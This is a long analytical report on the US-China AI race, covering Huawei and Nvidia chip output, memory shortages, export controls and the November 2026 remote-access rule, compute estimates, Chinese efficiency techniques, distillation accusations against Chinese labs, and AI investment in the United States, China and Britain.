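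China and the United States both have AI chip designers besides Huawei and Nvidia. Cambricon and others add to China's total computing power, but Google and Amazon probably add more to the American total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. 80,000 Hours says the United States produces about 50 times as much as China.

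### Memory now, processors later

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, just before the United States banned its sale to China. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will have only the HBM that CXMT and XMC can make and any it can smuggle.

To see how much this matters, Epoch also estimated what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It split Nvidia's lead over that amount into two parts: how much more usable memory Nvidia has, and how much more computing power it pairs with each gigabyte.

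| | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

The figures in the first column fall because CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 100,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month for HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. The figures in the second column rise because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028 China could have far more memory but still get little computing power from it. Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s that year, and Nvidia nearly a hundred million.

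Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

In the long term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, so that it can fit more transistors into the same space using old lithography machines. The export controls don't cover many of the tools this requires, and China is already good at chip packaging. Huawei is trying the technique on phone chips first and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser processors in 2028.

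In Epoch's optimistic calculation for 2030, Chinese memory production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026, and Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but Huawei's output would have grown about fourfold a year for two years. If that growth continued, China could catch up with America by the mid-2030s, even if America doubled its compute every year. The forecast depends on CXMT meeting its targets and Huawei mastering several difficult manufacturing steps, so it is stronger evidence that China could catch up than that it probably will.

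### What Huawei's chips can already do

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known sites using Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to work out when each building starts up, partly from whether the fans on its cooling towers are moving. It estimates that the site had computing power equivalent to 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, and projects 141,000 in early 2028.

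This is small by American standards. In December 2025 the largest operating data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 Nvidia H200s, which do arithmetic at about the same speed as H100s. Companies were building larger ones.

But Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are enough to train a large model. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If all of Horinger worked on one model at a third of its theoretical speed, it would take about seven months to do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch's database lists for Grok 4. Given what happened with R2, it might be that nobody can yet make that many Huawei chips work together for seven months. Still, China seems to have enough computing power to train any one big model, but not enough to train many at once, run experiments and serve customers as well.

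### American chips in Chinese hands

Chinese companies get American chips by buying them legally, smuggling them or renting them abroad.

The legal route to advanced chips has narrowed, partly by China's own choice. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip allowed before. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau would now consider each sale instead of presuming refusal. Exporters must show, among other conditions, that the computing power they send will be no more than half of what goes to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

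McGuire warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Imports came nowhere near that number. The Chinese government told companies to hold off, and in early November it was still withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. Those chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

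McGuire called China's earlier refusal of a weaker chip "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones. But China kept refusing after it was offered better chips. Protecting its own chipmakers seems to have been a real aim, even if that seriously hurt its AI companies.

The companies instead used graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just under the limits in the export rules. They bought more than a million for AI work in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours.

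Smuggling is harder to measure. Juniewicz (2026) estimated in *Diversion and resale* that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. The low end is close to what court cases and press investigations have documented. Customs records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

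US rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but in practice, until November, those companies could easily rent the chips from data centres in countries such as Malaysia or Norway. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with a trained model.

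Estimates of how much compute China gets from overseas data centres differ only a little. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that these centres supplied about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress put rented chips at 24% and smuggled chips at 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. On the institute's figures, nearly half of China's compute may have come through channels the American government wants to close.

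### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to provide "significant" amounts of compute from controlled chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

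The threshold is low. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. The engineers with the suitcases probably had about 2,400 chips, assuming the usual eight to a server.

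The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. The exemption could be hard to enforce at a company like ByteDance, which needs chips for both TikTok's recommendations and its chatbot. The bureau will also judge applications case by case, so a later administration, or this one after a deal with Beijing, could approve many of them.

The rule is already having some effect. Tencent's president said the rule could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Korea JoongAng Daily cites reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia, and that distributors of Nvidia chips are refusing to supply anyone who rents to Chinese companies, even below the threshold. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected the compute that Chinese firms could use abroad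 to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

### How much each country has

80,000 Hours claims that America has roughly 16 times China's computing power, but this figure is hard to trace to a calculation, and other estimates are lower. The AI Futures Project put the ratio at five to one in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had access to about an eighth of the world's compute, or 2.5 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. If America had three-quarters of the total, the ratio would be six to one.

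These older ratios are probably too low for the end of 2026, because Nvidia alone produced more computing power that year than ChinaTalk's world total. As a rough update, adding Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents to the earlier 20 million gives 43 million, and America's three-quarters share is about 32 million. If the 1 million that Chinese companies rent are 24% of the compute they can use, their total is about 4.2 million, and the ratio is about eight to one. Leaving out rented and smuggled chips cuts China's total to about 2.3 million and raises the ratio to about 14 to one.

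A ratio of 16 is believable for chips that China has at home legally, but it looks too high for everything its companies were using before the new rule. My estimate leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon made in 2026, which would raise the ratio somewhat. The choice of ratio matters most over short periods. If American compute doubles each year, China's would have to grow eightfold a year to match it by the end of 2028 if it starts at a sixteenth of America's, but less than sixfold a year if it starts at an eighth.

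Britain has much less computing power than the United States or China. Its most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. The government plans to expand public research computing twentyfold by 2030, to the equivalent of roughly 110,000 H100s. Private plans are bigger, though announced chips often arrive late or not at all. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it and its partners would install up to 120,000 Blackwell chips in Britain by the end of 2026, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

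| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23,000,000 |
| Compute Chinese firms could use, end of 2026 (rough, before the new rule) | 4,200,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Private chips announced for Britain by the end of 2026 | 300,000 |
| Britain's public research computing, planned for 2030 | 110,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,400 |

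Even if all its plans succeed, Britain will have less computing power than Huawei produces in six months. This comparison understates what researchers in London can use, because Google DeepMind trains its models on Google's chips, wherever they are located.

### Do the export controls work?

The controls have reduced the computing power that China can produce, as Huawei's smaller processors and its chips without HBM show. McGuire, who supports the controls, argues that Huawei's poor output is evidence that they are working. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls.

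Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Export controls don't explain all of this gap, because the start-ups had far less money and would have bought far fewer chips than Anthropic even without the controls.

Critics of the controls argue that they will backfire by forcing China to build its own industry. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, as saying that Chinese chipmakers now "have the whole Chinese market". Nvidia's share of that market fell from about 90% before the controls to 55% in 2025, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has thanked Trump. Having more customers also helps Huawei improve its software, because Chinese developers who have to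 use its Ascend chips find faults that it can then fix.

A bigger market helps Chinese chipmakers only a little while they can't supply the customers they already have. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and others are waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Chinese chipmakers are held back by a lack of machines and memory. Selling China more Nvidia chips probably wouldn't persuade it to stop developing its own. The government named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the controls on AI chips, and in 2026 it turned away H200s that its companies badly needed.

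The critics have a stronger argument about lithography machines. Being cut off from ASML gives China a strong reason to develop its own, and a breakthrough there would weaken every other control. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Pak that four years of work on replacements for restricted tools could begin to produce results in 2027. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese versions of the most advanced machines until after 2030. If Epoch is right, the controls give America an advantage for the rest of this decade but lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry in the next. On balance, that would help America if transformative AI arrives by 2030, but perhaps hurt it if transformative AI arrives in 2036.

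Export controls on finished chips have been much leakier than those on chipmaking machines, but enforcement seems to help. Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict shipments to the country, and China's recorded imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries.

Zhipu will be an early test of whether Chinese developers can manage without rented chips. It had planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, in November. Reuters reported that the model still wasn't out and that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. A few months' delay at one company wouldn't prove much, since AI companies often miss release dates. But if several Chinese developers fall behind in 2027, the rule will be the obvious explanation. If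 they instead train competitive models on Huawei's chips, as Meituan did with LongCat on Chinese chips, the critics will have a much stronger argument.

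## How Chinese developers stay close with fewer chips

China has perhaps an eighth to a sixteenth of America's computing power, yet its best models are only about six months behind America's. An April 2026 essay by Epoch AI describes three ways a developer with little compute can keep up: inventing more efficient methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training its model on the answers of stronger models. Epoch thinks that only invention could take a follower past the leader, and that the other two mostly keep it close behind. All three narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader, because a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold if both developers halve the compute they need.

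### Inventing more efficient methods

The best-known Chinese efficiency technique is probably multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving part of V3's design, which DeepSeek described in its technical report.

When a model writes a new token, it looks back at all the earlier ones through many "attention heads", each of which picks out different information. For every earlier token, each head needs a key, a list of numbers used to judge how relevant the token is, and a value, a list holding the information to pass on. Recalculating these lists at every step would be slow, so the model stores them. Each layer of V3 has 128 heads, and each key and value would normally have 128 numbers:

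128 heads × (128 + 128) = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer

Much of this is redundant. V3 learns to compress it into one list of 512 numbers, from which it can recover what every head needs, and stores 64 more numbers to record the token's position. That makes 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes a number, a 100,000-token conversation takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so, ignoring the memory the model itself takes up, one chip can handle several such conversations at once instead of a fraction of one.

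DeepSeek's advantage over other developers was smaller than 57-fold, because they already saved memory by having groups of attention heads share keys and values. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B does this and needs about 33 gigabytes for the same conversation. That is still almost five times what V3 needs, even though V3 is a far larger model.

AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in this kind of efficiency research. They are still producing new designs. When it released GLM-5.4 on November 23, 2026, Zhipu claimed that the 750-billion-parameter model performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

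Epoch expects the big American companies to find new methods at least as fast as the Chinese ones, even though a shortage of chips may encourage invention. It suggests that a developer with little compute has more reason to try a risky idea that might save a lot of it, while a company with much larger training runs loses more if the idea fails. But testing ideas takes up most of AI companies' compute, and some inventions save more compute at larger scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is one of these, so it helped the companies with the most chips more than others. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models.

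American companies can also use what Chinese developers publish, including latent attention. To overtake its rivals through invention, a Chinese company would need either a discovery that they were slow to adopt or a steady supply of smaller discoveries.

### Copying the leaders' methods

It's much easier to build something when you know it can be done. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a tenth as many as o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess.

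In an older example of copying, from biology, a small academic team came close to matching DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The team released a similar system, RoseTTAFold, seven months after AlphaFold 2's success and before DeepMind had published the full method. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used roughly half as much compute.

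Copying a model takes time even when the method is known. A company that understood a rival's new model on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving during that time. Even with copying, Chinese companies still bear most of the expense of research. Zhipu and MiniMax still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

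ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares China to a cyclist who is "drafting", or saving energy by riding close behind another. For Chinese developers, this includes learning from blog posts and gossip, stealing secrets, and buying training material similar to what the Americans used, but at lower prices. A company can't overtake by drafting alone, because once it reaches the front it has nobody to follow. But drafting could help it get close enough for one good invention to put it ahead.

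### Training on stronger models' answers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only a model's text, so people now also use the word for training on a stronger model's answers.

The developer asks the teacher questions that exercise the skill it wants, and records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning. It then discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a small example that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

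Training a student model on a teacher's outputs takes little compute because the teacher has already found the solutions. American companies improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model may fail many times before it finds a good solution, while the student needs to train only on the solution. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Epoch estimates that those examples total about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train V3.

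Smaller students learn less. These are the scores of R1 and of four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on its answers:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics contest) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
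| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. For the same R1 answers, Epoch found a severalfold saving on GPQA and a more than hundredfold saving on another set of mathematics problems. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch guesses that distillation can cut compute severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere.

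A distilled model could surpass its teacher if the developer improved it further with reinforcement learning. But that takes a lot of compute, so the developer would again have to compete on chips and inventions. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that distilling Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would hardly allow ByteDance to get ahead. ByteDance may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, which is the reason The Information gave.

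American companies get much of their training material by paying human experts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) describes this as distilling from people. Firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay specialists in fields like medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts too, so its developers could replace some of what they get from American models, but it would cost them more.

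### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained on its data without permission. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. The later figures below come from a letter to two US senators, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, and from a September report covered in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and CafeF's *Gần 190 triệu lượt trong 3 tháng*.

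| Date of accusation | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| February 23, 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | More than 16 million |
| June 10, 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million from April 22 to June 5 |
| September 10, 2026 | Alibaba | More than 151 million from May to July |
| September 10, 2026 | Moonshot | About 23 million from May to July |
| September 10, 2026 | DeepSeek | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |

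Adding up the rows could count some exchanges twice, because the two periods for Alibaba overlap. Anthropic also accused Zhipu and Xiaomi in September, and CafeF gives a total of almost 190 million exchanges for all five companies.

If the average exchange had 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch used for MiniMax, Alibaba would have collected about 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek were sending it their own customers' questions and showing them Claude's replies, so some of those exchanges may have been more useful for pleasing customers than for training.

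The US government has backed the accusations. On September 8 the FBI and other agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically extracted material from American models since 2024. One American official told Reuters the government considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Even Anthropic lists talent among the reasons Chinese models are close, along with distillation and export-control loopholes.

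Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited original changes to the model's architecture. Alibaba had not answered the June accusation when the state-run Global Times asked about it. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said the whole industry uses distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators also called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

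Tian is right that distillation is ordinary. Anthropic also calls it legitimate, but complains that the Chinese companies broke its terms of use and its ban on access from China. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, as it does in export controls, and it asked Congress to penalise its competitors. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

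Western companies also train on Chinese models' answers, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that this was lawful, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit the same use. An American start-up that wants to train on a stronger model's answers may therefore find it easier to use a Chinese model. The leading American companies gain less because few models are stronger than their own.

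### How much of the gap distillation closes

80,000 Hours cites researchers who estimated that China's shortage of computing power alone should put it about 13 months behind the United States, twice the measured lag of six and a half months. It attributes the difference to distillation and reports an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow America closely, but it mentions the institute's estimate, so its figure may not be independent.

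A simple formula gives the same numbers. It is a reconstruction, not the institute's own calculation:

lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(G)

R is America's compute divided by China's. G is how many times America's effective compute grows in a year, counting better algorithms as extra chips. The lag in years is ln R ÷ ln G. If R is 16 and G is about 13, the lag is 2.77 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 1.08 years, or 13 months. If R is 4, the lag halves to six and a half months. The fourfold increase in chips is this same halving expressed in chips instead of months, so it isn't separate evidence for the estimate.

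The result depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. The table shows the lag that compute alone would cause under different assumptions. G is 9 if compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, and 30 if algorithms improve tenfold instead.

| American compute relative to China's | G = 9 | G = 13 | G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 15 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 8 times | 11 months | 10 months | 7 months |
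| 4 times | 8 months | 6.5 months | 5 months |

With a ratio of eight, which is closer to what Chinese companies could use before the November rule, and a G of 13, distillation would have to explain only about three months. With a ratio of eight and a G of 30, it would explain almost nothing. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a still higher rate of algorithmic progress, a 60-fold yearly improvement in how efficiently later models match earlier ones. If that were right and compute grew threefold a year, even a ratio of 16 would cause a lag of only 6.4 months. A critic objected that the figure depends heavily on including models such as Grok 3, whose developers used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training. Models that catch up may also have been distilled, so using this figure for G would count some of distillation's effect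 as algorithmic progress.

The formula also assumes that Chinese developers' algorithms are always as good as American ones, which they achieve partly by copying. Suppose that without American ideas their algorithms would be a year behind, and that algorithms improve threefold a year. The effective ratio would then be 48 instead of 16, and the lag would be 18 months. On these assumptions, imitation of all kinds shortens China's lag by almost a year, about half of it through distillation.

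Finally, attributing everything left over to distillation ignores Chinese inventions and assumes that the two countries devote similar shares of their compute to their best models.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article put the current gap at three to six months, which implies a gain of anywhere from under three months to almost six. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the effect of the operations that Anthropic described in February "very mixed". It says developers use most distillation for harmless work such as cleaning up data they already have. The Alibaba operation came later and was much larger than those Anthropic described in February. Distillation probably shortens China's lag by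 a few months, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as half.

### Since the American companies tightened their defences

OpenAI and Anthropic became much better at blocking distillation in the autumn of 2026. By October, Anthropic said its new measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%, but warned that the reduction might not last. The measures could cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue.

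The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November 26, gives the first account of the effects in China. According to an unnamed source, the safeguards contributed to the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters. Another source said they had also slowed Moonshot, which had responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases are good enough to be worth learning from. If so, two companies can't stop distillation by themselves.

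If they all succeeded, and if distillation really is worth four times as many chips, the formula suggests that new Chinese models trained without it would at first be no better than existing ones trained with it. Chinese progress would stop for about six and a half months, and the lag would grow to 13 months. In practice the slowdown would probably be milder, because developers still have the answers they have already collected and can pay experts to write more.

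The American rule against renting chips abroad took effect only weeks after the new defences, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from the defences. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The source close to the company expected that gap to grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all access to foreign data centres, which would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until about mid-2027.

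## Companies, investment and unicorns in China, Silicon Valley and London

If the United States cuts off distillation and rented chips, Chinese developers will have to pay for more of their own experiments, training data and hardware. Alibaba could probably afford that, but Moonshot would probably need new investors first. Comparisons between countries tend to hide this difference because they add up investment or count start-ups without showing which companies could pay for a frontier model.

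### Who builds the models and what they live on

China's biggest AI developers fund AI with income from their other businesses. ByteDance earns its money mainly from advertising in its video apps, Alibaba from online shopping and cloud computing (renting out its computers), Tencent from games and the messaging app WeChat, and Baidu from its search engine.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are better known abroad than these groups, but Gul calls them minor players by comparison. The Hurun Research Institute, a Shanghai company known for its rich lists, valued ByteDance at about $485 billion and DeepSeek at $50 billion in June 2026, according to Dou's *China’s ByteDance, Ant Group, Shein Rank Among Top 10* (2026).

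The younger companies raised money in different ways. A hedge fund backed DeepSeek. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University, and both it and MiniMax later sold shares to the public. Moonshot is still private, and Hurun valued it at 136 billion yuan, or about $20 billion, according to Securities Times' *2026胡润全球独角兽榜单出炉* (2026). All of them sell access to their models, but none has another large business to support it.

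The American developers divide in much the same way. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising and can spend their profits on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and investors. Elon Musk's xAI did too before it became part of his rocket company, SpaceX. By late June 2026, SpaceX had gone public in the largest share offering ever, according to Sina Finance's *《2026全球独角兽榜》重磅发布* (2026).

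Google DeepMind, based in London, depends on Google for funding. The city's other well-known AI companies mostly do narrower work. Wayve makes software that drives cars, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Isomorphic Labs, an offshoot of DeepMind, designs drugs. Nscale, which Hurun values at about $15 billion, builds data centres.

One recent exception is Ineffable Intelligence, a research company whose founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. It raised more than $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, the largest first funding round for any European start-up, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK mints ten unicorns in six months* (2026).

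### Private investment

The investment figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also reproduces Epoch AI's revenue estimates. The capital spending figures are the investment firm Capital Group's estimates, as cited in Lee's *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026). The company values are Hurun's from June 2026. Chadha's *AI boom propels global unicorn club to record 1,603* (2026) gives those for Anthropic, OpenAI and ByteDance in dollars, and the value for Nscale is converted at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

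| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2013–2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | $34.1 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 172 |
| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | no estimate |
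| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2026 (forecast) | $791 billion | $118 billion | no estimate |
| Revenue of model developers, yearly rate by early 2026 | OpenAI $25 billion, Anthropic $19 billion | Zhipu $53 million | no estimate |
| Value of some private companies, June 2026 | Anthropic $965 billion, OpenAI $852 billion | ByteDance $480 billion, DeepSeek $50 billion | Nscale $15 billion |

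Google DeepMind's spending falls under the United States here. Zhipu's revenue figure is probably older than the American ones. Staff numbers would be of little use because the large companies publish them for the whole business, and most of Alibaba's employees don't work on AI models.

People most often quote the first row, which shows private investment in America at 23 times China's. Stanford defines private investment as the money that private AI companies raise from investors. A few enormous deals dominate it. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 alone was more than three times China's total for the year. Britain funded slightly more new AI companies than China did, with less than half the private investment.

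The measure leaves out what large companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on their own AI, as well as the money DeepSeek got from its hedge fund. This makes the gap in generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, look implausibly large. Stanford gives $163.6 billion for the United States and $1.5 billion for China, about 110 times as much, although Chinese models are only about six months behind.

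Capital spending, which covers data centres and other equipment, does include the large groups. By that measure, America spent 7.5 times as much as China in 2025 and should spend 6.7 times as much in 2026. The gap is much smaller than 23 to one because the large groups account for a bigger share of spending in China than in America.

Chinese start-ups raised over 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, according to Lee. That was almost three times as much as a year earlier and more than Stanford counted for the whole of 2025, although differences in method between the two sources may explain part of the jump. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the same quarter.

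### What state money adds

China's total is also too low because Stanford's private investment figures leave out government guidance funds. National and local governments set up these funds, often with other investors, to buy stakes in companies that the government wants to encourage. The funds are also meant to make a profit. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies.

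That is more than all the private investment in Chinese AI companies that Stanford recorded from 2013 to 2025. Adding the two gives about $316 billion and cuts America's lead over the period from 5.7 times to 2.4 times, although the two figures don't cover quite the same years.

It would be wrong to use 2.4 as the ratio today. Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion comes to $7.7 billion a year. If the funds had kept up that pace in 2025, China's total for the year would have been about $20 billion and America would have invested 14 times as much. Suppose instead that the funds had spent the whole amount in the ten years to 2023, and then continued at the same rate:

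285.9 ÷ (12.4 + 18.4) ≈ 9.3

Counting guidance funds might therefore reduce the 23-fold gap to between nine- and 14-fold. Nobody outside China seems to know how much these funds spent in 2025. Much of the $184 billion also went to companies that had little to do with frontier models, since most of the period it covers came before ChatGPT. If a guidance fund joined a private funding round, part of the money could be counted in both totals.

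The American and British governments mostly buy AI or pay for research instead of taking stakes in companies. According to Stanford HAI, the United States committed $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, and Britain committed $1.6 billion to contracts. The American total was less than a tenth of the country's private AI investment in 2025 alone.

China started a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $9 billion, in 2025. Lee writes that the authorities were also considering a network of AI data centres costing around 2 trillion yuan over five years, though the details weren't settled. The network would cost about $59 billion a year. If all of this were additional to the $118 billion that Chinese technology companies are expected to spend in 2026, the ratio of US to Chinese capital spending would fall from 6.7 to about 4.5. Some of the money would probably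 replace spending the companies had already planned.

Lee warns that state capital can fund data centres but can't make customers pay to use them. This matters less if the aim is to train a frontier model rather than to make money. A government that thinks transformative AI is close might accept years of losses. But new data centres would still need chips, which are harder for China to get than money.

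### San Francisco, London and four Chinese cities

America's AI companies are far more concentrated geographically than China's. California received $218 billion in private AI investment in 2025, over three-quarters of the US total. *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026) covers 97 generative AI companies worth $1 billion or more at the end of 2025. Companies within about an hour of San Francisco made up 91% of the total value, and no other city in the world had more than 2%.

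The 91% figure is a slight overstatement, because Gil counted only companies that earn most of their revenue from generative AI, which excludes ByteDance. The 97 companies were worth roughly $1.3 trillion, and he puts ByteDance's value at $300 billion, so including it would have given Beijing almost a fifth of the total.

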